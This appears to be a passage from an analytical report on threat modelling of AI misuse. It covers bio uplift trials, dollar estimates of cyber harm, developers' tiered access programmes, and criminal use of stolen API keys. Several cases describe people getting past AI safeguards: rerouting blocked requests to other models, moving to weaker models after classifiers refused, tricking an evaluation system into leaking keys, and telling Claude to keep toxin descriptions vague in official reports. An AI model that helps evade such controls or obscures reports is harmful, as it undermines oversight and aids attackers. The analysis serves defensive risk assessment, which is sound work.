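| 8 points | −6 to 22 | No | No | Undecided |
| 18 points | 13 to 23 | Yes | Yes | Above |

The 8-point result is the most likely to mislead. A developer could accurately report that it found neither statistically significant nor material uplift, although the true gain might be 20 points. The 3-point result is much better evidence of safety, even though it is statistically significant.

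We can read the laboratory trial in the same way. Vaccaro and colleagues give fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect that might be a safety concern. Hong and colleagues' interval for the core sequence has an upper bound of 2.62, so the trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give novices fivefold uplift under those conditions. If the threshold were twofold, the same data would not show whether the models reached it.

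Settling that question would be expensive. If 6.6% of novices succeed without a model and models make no difference, researchers would need about 460 people per group, by a standard approximation, for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling. That is six times as many as in the trial by Hong and colleagues, where each participant had up to eight weeks of laboratory time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a cheaper approach, which is to predict the uplift of new models from their benchmark scores and save human trials for spot checks and worrying cases. But strong benchmark scores did not translate into laboratory success in 2025, so researchers would first have to show that the predictions are accurate for physical tasks.

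### No material uplift in written biological plans

Gupta and colleagues tested their rule on an unnamed model before its release. They recruited 527 people with limited scientific training to write attack plans for invented scenarios. Some had only the internet, some had the model from the start, and others wrote a plan without the model on one day and revised it with the model on another. Experts rated the plans without knowing which ones were written with the model's help.

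The model provided no material uplift in biology, where about 140 people took part. Experts still judged its instructions to be of expert quality in 19% of the biological plans that people wrote or revised with it. Zhang and colleagues found large gains, which suggests that the kind of written task matters too. Zhang's participants mostly answered separate questions with correct answers, while Gupta's had to produce a whole plan that experts found convincing. The studies may also have used different models.

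Only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Gupta and colleagues say that the developer trained the model further and updated its content filters before release, and that it no longer exceeded their thresholds when retested. The original result therefore describes what the model could do without the protections added before public release.

The rule makes uplift quite hard to find because the model has to help with both new plans and revised ones. A model that was very good at writing plans but poor at improving them would not count as providing uplift. Gupta and colleagues also adjust for the number of comparisons by demanding stronger evidence from each. With 20 comparisons, the probability of a result arising by chance would have to be below 0.25%, instead of the usual 5%. This protects against false alarms, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such strict corrections can hide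 real risks, and they regard a missed danger as the worse error. They recommend reporting results with and without the correction.

The comparison for revised plans could instead overstate the model's effect. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement could have come from having a second day to work on it. A third group that revised its plans using only the internet would have separated the effect of the model from that of the extra day.

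### What Anthropic's biological cases add

Neither laboratory trial used a model released in 2026, and there seems to be no public trial that did. Anthropic's September 2026 report provides some evidence about newer models. It describes five cases of people using Claude for research that could support biological weapons as well as medicine. Anthropic doesn't assert that any of these people intended harm.

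One platform gave dozens of life scientists in places that Anthropic doesn't serve access to American models. Some had links to military institutions. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. The platform's operator modified the service to send sensitive requests to other companies' models, and regained access to Claude within days of a ban.

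Another researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan studies of a virus with pandemic potential. Because classifiers blocked this work on Anthropic's stronger models, the researcher did all of it on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judges that these models gave limited help, mostly clerical work on data analysis and study design. When a developer protects its best models most heavily, people whose requests fail there can be expected to move to weaker models with fewer safeguards, so the threat model has to include what they can do with those.

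In a third case, a reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour for research on a family of dangerous viruses. The research aimed to weaken a virus, and the classifiers allowed it. In the other two cases, researchers on state-supported programmes were studying toxins, largely for medical purposes. One of them told Claude to keep the descriptions of certain toxins and proteins vague in official progress reports.

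All five cases involve working scientists, whereas the trials tested novices. We can infer almost nothing about scientists with a laboratory, colleagues and years of training from a trial that finds little uplift for undergraduates. Such scientists have already overcome most of the obstacles that stopped the participants in Hong and colleagues' trial, and can recognise a model's mistakes. Anthropic also separates the two groups. It was referring to sophisticated users when it said that Claude Opus 4 was well below the dangerous level, but the safeguards on such models were mainly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons. Anthropic can no longer give the same assurance for its current models, so it has put stronger restrictions on some of them, most notably Claude Fable 5.

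The cases also provide evidence about demand that no trial could, because trial volunteers use whichever models the researchers give them. These scientists went to considerable trouble to reach American models and changed models when one refused. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This roughly indicates how much such work takes place on one developer's models, although it leaves out anyone whose links Anthropic missed.

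The cases can't be used to measure uplift, because Anthropic inferred how much Claude helped from the conversations alone. An hour is very fast for a grant application, but writing the application may not have been holding the research back. To measure uplift, researchers could give trained scientists a harmless project of similar difficulty, let half of them use a current model, and compare how long each group takes to get a working result.

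## Calculating the expected harm of public access to a cyber-capable model

A trial with volunteers can show how much a model helps with one harmless task, but not how much damage criminals would do in a year if they could all rent it. To estimate that damage, researchers have to combine test scores with judgements about how many attackers there are, how often they try and what their victims lose. In December 2025 one group did this for nine kinds of cyberattack. In July 2026 another group went further and estimated, in dollars, the harm from releasing one particular model to the public.

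### Splitting an attack into steps

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes each kind of attack with four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt. Their product is the expected harm per year. The paper's nine scenarios range from an amateur diverting a company's invoice payments to a state service stealing secrets.

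The chance of success is the hardest of the four to estimate directly, so Murray and colleagues split each attack into the MITRE ATT&CK tactics it requires. The attacker has to succeed at every step, so the chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the chances for the steps, each estimated on the assumption that the step before it worked. In an invented example, an attack with five steps that each succeed 60% of the time would succeed about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). If a model made one of those steps certain to succeed, the overall chance would rise only to 13%. A model has to help at several steps, or at one that almost always fails, to make a big difference.

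Murray and colleagues first estimated all four quantities for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, using records of past attacks and the advice of security experts. They then had to decide how the quantities would change as models improve. A controlled trial would be the best evidence, as they acknowledge, but trials are expensive, can't include state spies, and can only test models that already exist. (Meta ran one with human volunteers in 2024 as part of its CyberSecEval 3 tests, but the model was far weaker than the ones discussed below.)

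The researchers used test scores as key risk indicators, which are measurable proxies for a risk that nobody can measure directly. One test, Cybench, has 40 security puzzles ranked by how quickly the fastest human team solved each. The other, BountyBench, has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. For a given task, the researchers asked experts to imagine a model that could solve it and everything easier, and to estimate quantities such as how many attackers there would be and how often each step would succeed.

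Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each gave a best guess and a plausible range for every quantity, discussed the results with the others, and then revised the figures. This took about 50 estimates per person for one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security experts with different backgrounds.

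A simulation combined the experts' answers. Each run picked one expert at random, drew a value for each quantity from that expert's range, and multiplied the values. This was repeated many times. Because each run used only one expert, a pessimist's high guesses were never multiplied by an optimist's low ones, and the spread of results reflected how much the experts disagreed.

### Which attacks AI made worse

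Murray and colleagues define volume uplift as the number of attacks with AI divided by the number without it. The number of attacks is the number of attackers times the attempts each one makes. In the earlier hypothetical example of fraud crews, attempts rose from 80,000 to 120,000 a year, a volume uplift of 1.5. A higher chance of success accounted for the rest of the 80% increase in losses.

The table shows the estimated effect of the best models available in October 2025. At that point, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve 55% of Cybench, and an OpenAI programming agent could solve 12.5% of BountyBench.

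| Scenario | Expected harm | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur phishing and invoice fraud | Up, by more than in any other scenario | One of the two largest volume uplifts |
| Data theft using bought passwords | Up | The other large volume uplift, but no better chance of success |
| Stealing access to sell to other criminals | Up | Better chance of success |
| Flooding a service to knock it offline | Up | Better chance of success |
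| Ransomware against small companies | Up | More attackers and many more successful attacks |
| Ransomware against large companies | Down | Hardly any more attackers, and smaller ransoms |
| Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | Up | Better chance of success |
| Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | Up | Better chance of success, but little help with sophisticated exploits |
| State espionage | Down | Fewer attacks and a lower chance of success |

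The attacker's skill did not predict the size of the effect. The main cause of the effect varied between scenarios, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. The simulated experts thought more frequent attempts would attract the police and leave attackers short of equipment. That now looks too cautious, because Anthropic later found single operators handling dozens of victims in parallel.

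The estimates were considerably higher for a model that could solve every task in both tests, but they still showed no clear sign that ransomware gangs would move from small companies to large ones. They showed some sign that saboteurs would be drawn to larger sites, although successful attacks by saboteurs increased less there than at small sites.

Access to a model is unlikely to make spies worse at spying, since they could choose not to use it. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would cause friction and might mislead their users, but conceded that a top state service could mostly avoid these problems. Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The baseline ranges were often very lopsided, with a small chance of an enormous value, and the simulated experts tended to replace them with narrow, symmetric ones.

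An invented example shows how this can produce a fall. Suppose the baseline ransom is most likely to be $1 million but could be anywhere from $0 to $20 million. The simulation calculates the average by counting the most likely value four times and each extreme once, which gives (0 + 4 + 20)/6 = $4 million. A simulated expert then estimates that with AI the most likely ransom is $1.5 million, within a range of $0.5 million to $3 million. The average is now (0.5 + 6 + 3)/6, or about $1.6 million, which is 60% lower even though the expert raised the most likely ransom by half.

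Human and simulated experts both estimated the scenario of ransomware attacks on small companies, so their figures can be compared. The simulated estimates of the chances of success were within 6% of the human ones on average, but those for the number of attackers and the size of losses were as much as 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total harm were much larger, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. If the same is true of the other eight scenarios, their results are too low. But the human estimates weren't obviously right either. The human experts disagreed widely about the number of attackers and the size of losses, and one, who had apparently overlooked the baseline, gave a figure for a world with AI that was a third of it.

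Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They assume that every attacker has unrestricted use of the model and that defenders don't improve. They suggest that a later version could multiply the result by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted use, and the July 2026 calculation does something similar.

### Putting a price on a public release

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) wanted to compare companies' thresholds by converting them into dollars of expected harm per year. Their formula is attempts × chance of success × harm per success, where attempts are counted across all attackers.

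The calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, and divides that total among ten kinds of attack. It then estimates the harm that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it through a public API. For ransomware against large companies, it assumes that there are 50,000 attempts a year without AI, and that the model would add 10% more, or 5,000, of which 60% would succeed. At $4 million for each success, the added harm would be 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion a year.

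| Kind of attack | Extra attempts per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Simple malware | 3 million | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against smaller companies | 50,000 | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
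| Ransomware against large companies | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Data theft from large companies | 2,500 | 60% | $4 million | $6 billion |
| Four kinds of highly sophisticated attack | About 160 | 1% or less | $50 million to $10 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Total | | | | $67.9 billion |

Anterola and colleagues then multiply the total by a factor that depends on how the model is released. Public API access has a factor of 1. Open weights have a factor of 2 for every kind of attack, because users can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. For access limited to verified users, the factor ranges from 0.001 for the least skilled attackers to 0.09 for state services, which are better at passing for legitimate customers.

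| Release condition | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | $67.9 billion |
| Public API with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Verified users only | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | Less than $0.01 billion |

The multipliers also change which attackers matter most. Attacks on large companies make up 27% of the added harm under public access but about half of what remains when only verified users have the model. A developer that restricts access this way would worry less about the volume of phishing and more about capable criminals with a convincing cover story.

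Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with $1 billion, a figure from California's SB 53. This 2025 law requires developers to address catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. To bring $67.9 billion below $1 billion, access controls would have to cut exposure to less than 1/67.9, or about 1.5%, of its level on a public API. The table's figure for verified users is well below this only because of the multipliers the researchers chose. They present the 1.5% as a target that auditors could check, and don't claim that any existing programme meets it.

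The public release is hypothetical, since Anthropic didn't offer Mythos Preview through a public API. The researchers chose Mythos Preview because it was the most capable model that had public test results and whose developer had no cyber threshold.

### The range behind the 60%

Most of the numbers in the calculation are the researchers' own assumptions. The 60% chance of success against large companies comes from a test built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company's network in 6 of 10 attempts. The test, a cyber range called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it.

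Anterola and colleagues wanted an indicator that is relevant to real attacks, that others have validated, and that the best models haven't mastered. Cybench no longer qualified, because models solved about 93% of it. So by mid-2026, one of Murray and colleagues' two tests was close to the perfect score they had treated as a future possibility in 2025. Models could still improve on BountyBench, but it covers only one phase of an attack. The Last Ones tests whether a model can continue from one step to the next, which is closer to what OpenAI's High level describes. It was weakest on validation, since nobody outside AISI had yet replicated the results.

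When first tested, GPT-5.5 completed the range in two of ten attempts, an observed success rate of 20%. Because ten attempts are very few, the 95% confidence interval that Anterola and colleagues give is wide, at roughly 3% to 56%. The same method gives the intervals for the other models in the table.

| Model | Completed attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 of 15 | 0% to 22% |
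| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| GPT-5.5, first result | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| GPT-5.5, later result | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |

Anterola and colleagues list the success rate of Opus 4.6 as below 5%, but ten failed attempts are too few to establish that. A model with a 20% success rate would fail all ten attempts in about one test out of nine. The intervals for GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos Preview also overlap a great deal, so ten attempts each are too few to measure the difference in their success rates.

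Scores also depend on how much computing the testers pay for, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Anterola and colleagues report that performance rose by up to 59% when the budget increased from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and it hadn't levelled off. An attacker who spends more than the testers could therefore do better than the published score. The attacker can also retry if failed attempts have no consequences. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, three attempts have a 49% chance of at least one success.

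### A threshold that a single success can trigger

Anterola and colleagues also use the range to propose a minimum threshold for all developers. A model would need stronger safeguards if it completed The Last Ones at a rate distinguishable from zero, with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens and a number of attempts chosen in advance. They justify this threshold without relying on the dollar figures, on the grounds that no model had completed the range before 2026. A shared threshold would have covered both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. In April 2026, GPT-5.5's results led OpenAI to apply its safeguards for a High model, while Mythos Preview's results triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy.

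The rule requires the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero, which is meant to prevent one lucky attempt from triggering it. But with the kind of interval the researchers chose, any single success puts the lower end above zero. Kimi K3's interval starts at 0.3%, so its one success would be enough. A model with a true success rate of 1% would trigger the rule in about 10% of tests with ten attempts and 63% of tests with a hundred. Requiring the lower end to exceed 5% would fix this, since a model would then need three successes in ten attempts to trigger the rule. The researchers avoided a figure like 5% because someone would have to justify it, but they also need to justify a rule that any single success can trigger.

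The range may soon be too easy for comparing the best models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, leading American models averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps by July 2026, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview in April. The newer Mythos Preview completed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts.

### How hypothetical is the public release?

Mythos Preview wasn't on a public API, but models with similar scores now are. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics pointed out as early as June that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. The Decoder reports that by July four publicly available models had completed The Last Ones, the best in six or seven of ten attempts. The testers had switched off safeguards that ordinary customers face, so those customers' access is closer to the calculation's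 "public API with safety filters" than to unrestricted access.

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed the range once, and TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released its weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British institute and its American counterpart, found Kimi K3 significantly less capable than the best cyber models.

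If we put Kimi K3's 10% success rate into the formula, keep the other rows the same and double the result for open weights, the added harm is about $106 billion a year. This is well above the $67.9 billion for Mythos Preview on a public API, even though Kimi K3 is a much weaker attacker. The open-weights multiplier more than offsets the difference in capability, and the researchers give no measurement to support it.

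### Does the total depend on the test?

The range score affects only the two rows for attacks on large companies. Each 10 percentage points of success adds $3 billion in expected harm, so GPT-5.5's first score adds $6 billion, or between about $0.8 billion and $17 billion across its interval. A model that never completed the range would still add $49.9 billion. On these assumptions, the expected harm from public access to any model that helps this much with phishing and fraud would be at least about fifty times $1 billion, whatever its score on The Last Ones.

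The choice of indicator is therefore rather strange, because phishing, malware, email fraud and smaller ransomware attacks account for 73% of the total. None of the candidate tests that Anterola and colleagues considered measures how well a model deceives people, and Murray and colleagues' tests had the same gap. The hospital would learn more about the threat from most of its attackers by testing a model on fraudulent emails than by testing it on a 32-step network attack.

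The four rows dominate because of how the researchers divided the $500 billion. They chose the number of attempts, chance of success and loss for each kind of attack so that the ten rows would add up to that total, and they acknowledge that the dominance of common crime is a modelling choice. The $500 billion estimate has a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. All the results scale with it, so the maximum exposure that keeps the harm below $1 billion could be from about 0.7% to 7% of public access.

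The calculation also applies the improved success rates only to the extra attempts, as if no existing attackers would use the model, which makes the total too low. If the existing attempts in the first six rows also succeeded at the improved rates, the added harm would be about $164 billion. The estimate of extra attempts may be too low as well. The researchers assume 10% more ransomware attempts against large companies, but the labour savings Anthropic reported for the GTG-1002 espionage campaign would let the same staff make five to ten times as many. One well-organised group isn't typical of all attackers, but Anterola and colleagues point out that the volume of automated attacks may come to depend more on the model than on the number of criminals.

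### An undefended network

The 60% success rate is probably too high for attacks on real companies. AISI says its ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. The attack also starts from inside the network. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* likewise says that GPT-5.5's score doesn't measure how the model would do against a well-protected target.

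Anterola and colleagues also estimated the chance by multiplying seven steps, using figures from the ransomware scenario of Murray and colleagues:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.084

The 8.4% figure is about a seventh of the 60% from the cyber range. They call the gap an open question and use 60%. The gap isn't very surprising, since the range skips the first step, getting in, and the figures for the steps come from an attack with a different goal. With 8.4%, attacks on large companies would add $2.5 billion in expected harm instead of $18 billion.

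The chance could be lower still. Suppose, for illustration, that one attempt in ten gets into the network and that half of those escape detection. The chance then falls from 60% to 3%, and attacks on large companies add $0.9 billion, which is less than the benchmark even before accounting for access controls.

The researchers' total includes the help AI gives attackers but not the help it gives defenders, so they test whether their conclusion about public access holds with better defences. If defensive AI prevented half of the added harm from the four common kinds of attack, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. If it prevented all of that harm, the total would be $18.25 billion, still far above the benchmark.

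But almost all of that $18.25 billion depends on the 60%. With 3% instead, about $1.1 billion remains, which is too close to the benchmark to support a firm conclusion. The result holds under either change alone but not under both. Preventing all the added phishing and fraud is an extreme assumption, so the harm from public access would probably still exceed $1 billion a year by this count. However, the evidence for that is mostly about common fraud and has little to do with the new ability that the range measures.

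### A yearly total and a single disaster

SB 53's $1 billion benchmark refers to damage from one incident, while the $67.9 billion is the total for a year of incidents, including nearly two million successful phishing attacks that cost $10,000 each. Anterola and colleagues recognise this and say they use the legal figure only for scale. But they derive the 1.5% target from this comparison, so it matters whether the comparison is valid.

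A billion dollars is 0.2% of $500 billion, so any tool that made the world's cybercriminals 0.2% more productive would exceed the benchmark. Good translation software or cheaper cloud computing might well do so, yet nobody proposes to restrict those to verified users. A yearly limit could still be useful, but it would have to be much higher or apply only to some kinds of attack.

We can instead use the calculation to estimate how many incidents of the kind SB 53 describes the model would cause. Only two rows, disruption of critical infrastructure and compromise of a whole nation's systems, have an average loss above $1 billion. Together they add 0.0026 successful attacks a year, or one about every 380 years. Attacks on widely used software suppliers add one success every three years, with an average loss of $500 million, and some of those would presumably cost more than $1 billion. The calculation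 therefore predicts a very large increase in ordinary crime but very few extra catastrophes.

That prediction depends heavily on the researchers' assumption that a model like Mythos Preview gives the most sophisticated attackers almost no help. They set the success rate of the extra attempts at 1% or less because they expect most to come from less skilled newcomers who fail. In their baseline, existing elite groups succeed 10% to 20% of the time, and the calculation does not raise those rates. If it raised them by a tenth, for example from 10% to 11%, the four rows would add another $9 billion a year. The researchers rate the evidence on elite attackers as unimportant because it hardly affects their total, but for the disasters that SB 53 describes, it matters more than anything else in the table.

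### Could crime figures confirm it?

We can roughly test the formula on GPT-5.5. If we treat its public version as a filtered API and use its first range score, the formula gives about $33 billion of added harm a year, a 6.5% increase in global cybercrime. Nobody could detect that increase, because the existing total might be $100 billion or $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI, which were $16.6 billion in 2024, cover only a small part of the harm and can rise simply because more victims report.

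Individual rows of the table are easier to check. Anterola and colleagues assume 8 million successful account takeovers a year without AI, and their figures for a filtered API imply about 1.2 million more, a rise of 14%. A large bank or email provider might notice a rise of that size in its own records, although it would have to allow for changes in its defences and customer numbers. Insurers could do the same for ransomware. If account takeovers stayed flat while public models improved, the estimate in the largest row would be too high, and the researchers could correct it without estimating the global cost of cybercrime.

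## Who gets access: verified-user programmes and stolen credentials

Anterola and colleagues calculated, using multipliers they chose themselves, that limiting a cyber-capable model to verified users would remove more than 99% of the harm that public access would add. To replace those assumptions with evidence, a threat modeller has to find out what verified users can do that ordinary customers can't, how hard it is to pass as a verified user, and how often criminals use other people's accounts.

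### OpenAI's tiers

A trusted access programme gives verified users abilities that the developer withholds from the public. OpenAI started one, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals who passed an automated identity check got fewer refusals on security work, and a few organisations got more permissive models. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added higher tiers for people willing to do more to prove they work in cyber defence. Users in the highest tier got GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled software without its source code.

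In May, OpenAI launched Daybreak with three levels: GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, the same model with trusted access, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as Business Today's *OpenAI takes on Anthropic's Claude Mythos with new cybersecurity AI system Daybreak* (2026) reported. The two present tiers, Blue and Red, date from August and sit above ordinary access. (An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw.)

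| Access | Who qualifies | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any paying customer | Code review and patching, with most requests for exploits refused |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved people and organisations doing authorised defensive work | General models with looser limits, for finding flaws, analysing malware, responding to attacks and checking patches |
| Daybreak Red | Approved teams whose authorised work includes developing exploits or imitating attackers | Models trained for security work: GPT-5.6-Cyber and, for selected customers, GPT-6 Cyber |

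OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists the controls as identity verification, account security, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal attestations. Organisations applying to OpenAI are asked to identify themselves, name a contact and say what they want the access for. Since 1 September, individual members have had to use hardware security keys, small devices that confirm a login.

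These checks establish who an applicant is and what they have promised, but not what they will do. A signed promise matters to a security company that could lose its reputation and a contract, but hardly at all to a gang applying under a false name, so OpenAI continues to monitor verified users.

### Two Critical models

In April, OpenAI argued that risk depends on the user and their level of access as well as on the model. It rates both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber Critical in cybersecurity, but offers them to different groups of users. Astra went first to organisations in Daybreak and was due to reach paying ChatGPT users and API developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November 2026, is open only to selected Red customers, though CNA reports that OpenAI will extend it to all approved Red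 customers.

GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks on RemoteExploitBench, while Astra refused every one, even with Blue access (ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026)). GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task, so the test probably has about 20. Although the test is small, luck does not explain the difference between 19 completed tasks and none.

Most of this difference comes from permission. GPT-6 Cyber is also more capable than Astra, but by a much smaller margin. On a test of finding weaknesses in websites, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of them and Astra found 32%.

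OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the share of security requests that each model completes with and without Blue. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, is rated High.

| Type of request | Sol, standard | Sol, Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Imitate an attacker to test defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

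An ordinary customer who simply asks for an exploit is therefore slightly less likely to get one from the Critical model than from the High one. With Blue access, the customer gets one from Astra 38 times as often as without it. Blue still doesn't unlock the most advanced work, such as chaining several exploits together. In OpenAI's test of such requests, Astra with Blue fully completed 3.5%, Sol with Blue 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%.

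The hospital's team should therefore make a separate entry in its threat model for each level of access to Astra. The entry for ordinary customers can't be zero, because the public version still reviews code and writes patches, as Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* notes, and finding a flaw takes the same work whether the person wants to fix it or exploit it. The percentages also describe people who ask openly. An attacker who gets past the refusals could use Astra's full ability, which is what the Critical rating describes.

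The level of access can also change while a customer is using the model. OpenAI refuses more requests from accounts it considers higher-risk, including most requests for security work that both attackers and defenders do. It may also watch an account more closely, invite its owner to apply for trusted access, or ban it.

### Anthropic's arrangements

Guru and colleagues briefly describe three Anthropic controls. On its most capable models, Anthropic automatically blocks requests for prohibited work, such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. Its Cyber Verification Program lets defenders continue work that could also serve an attack. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic studies how its most capable model could help attackers before offering the model to the wider public.

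The first two have close counterparts at OpenAI, which also screens requests as they arrive and runs Blue for defenders. Glasswing differs because Anthropic holds back a whole model, whereas OpenAI put Astra on general sale and held back some of its abilities. Someone with a stolen ordinary account can try to get round Astra's refusals, but cannot reach the model Anthropic holds back. But defenders outside the project get no help from that model either, not even with code review.

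Guru and colleagues give no refusal or error rates, so we can't tell which company is stricter. Their findings do bear on a cruder control, which is to reserve programming agents for verified users. About 80% of the 832 banned accounts had misused Claude Code, but attackers who used only the chat window or only the API had risk scores statistically indistinguishable from those of attackers who used the agent. Restricting the agent might therefore just move attackers to the chat window or the API.

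### Why steal a key?

An API key is a string of characters that identifies a customer to the developer's servers. Anyone who has the key can send requests that are billed to that customer. A session token similarly identifies a user who has already logged in.

Anthropic describes a criminal trade in stolen access to AI models. Customers accidentally expose API keys in published code, mobile apps and websites, and criminals also steal keys with malware disguised as AI software. Brokers buy the stolen access and supply it to resellers, who offer cheap use of well-known models and replace each key when it runs out. Anthropic says all the keys in the cases it links to ShinyHunters and GTG-50020 came from customers' systems and none from its own.

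Some resellers also cheat their buyers. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, advertised cheap Claude access but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers. Criminals who buy from such resellers may therefore be using a weaker model than they think, and credentials stolen from honest customers may give other criminals access to Claude.

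A stolen key can be sold in an established market, and it also gives an attacker computing power. Attacks can use a lot of it, because an agent may try many approaches before one succeeds. OpenAI's own search for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, cost $1.2 million, according to TechCrunch as relayed by The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. It produced 948 working exploits, at about $1,270 each if the sum covers the whole effort. An attacker paying that bill would have to choose targets carefully, but one with a stolen key can let an agent keep trying at someone else's expense.

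Finally, a stolen key hides the attacker's identity. The developer sees and records the requests as coming from an established customer with a normal history. If the hospital left its appointment chatbot's key exposed, a gang could use it to attack other hospitals, with the first hospital paying for the requests and appearing responsible for them. The developer might then ban that hospital while the gang switched to another stolen key.

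Stolen keys and resold access also make counts of attackers unreliable. One person who uses ten stolen keys in a month may appear as ten misbehaving customers, and banning all ten does not remove the attacker. A hundred buyers may also be using a single reseller's account.

### GTG-50029: a month on other people's keys

GTG-50029, a single French-speaking political hacker, attacked European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers in the spring of 2026. The month-long campaign ran entirely on stolen API keys. The hacker built a tool to find exposed keys and mixed the campaign's requests with those of the keys' owners.

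The hacker stole an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of data, including details of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and students' application records, some about children. They took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions from one campaign-management platform. The hacker combined this material with tens of millions of rows from older breaches and published a service that let anyone look up people linked to the targeted movement.

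The hacker needed an ordinary Claude model, not a restricted one, as well as a lot of computing time and a way to avoid notice. The stolen keys provided all three. ShinyHunters affiliates similarly used one victim's key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations.

### GTG-50020: looking for an unreleased model

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal actor, had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial-technology platforms. In one case, it took about 26 gigabytes of data and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million by extortion or by selling the data. It then turned to the AI industry, where it tricked an AI vendor's automated evaluation system into revealing credentials, including the vendor's working keys for several developers' models. From then on, it used those keys to run its attacks against the vendor and unrelated targets.

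In a later campaign from the same servers, GTG-50020 attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, trying to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes, and according to Anthropic all of them failed.

So the same actor easily got ordinary access but never got restricted access. This is the best public evidence that holding back a model can work against a determined criminal, but it is a single case, and Anthropic could report only the attempts it noticed. The case also shows that capable criminals will spend days trying to reach a restricted model. Anthropic says other groups have looked for a way in through vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes, so keeping a model restricted also depends on the security of each of these.

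GTG-50020 also mass-produced verified accounts on exchanges and online marketplaces, and took over identity checks that victims had completed themselves. The targets were not AI developers, so this doesn't show that the same methods would get anyone into Daybreak. But a developer that relies on identity checks should assume that people who make money by defeating them will apply for access.

People running influence operations also disguised their access to Claude by rotating between several ordinary accounts, using foreign phone numbers and going through third-party services.

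### Four things to measure

To credit a control in a threat model, we need to know how often it fails in each of four ways:

- False acceptances: the share of malicious applicants whom the developer approves.
- Account takeovers: the share of approved accounts that attackers steal in a year.
- Missed misuse: the share of harmful use that monitoring fails to stop in time.
- Legitimate work refused: the share of honest requests that the developer blocks.

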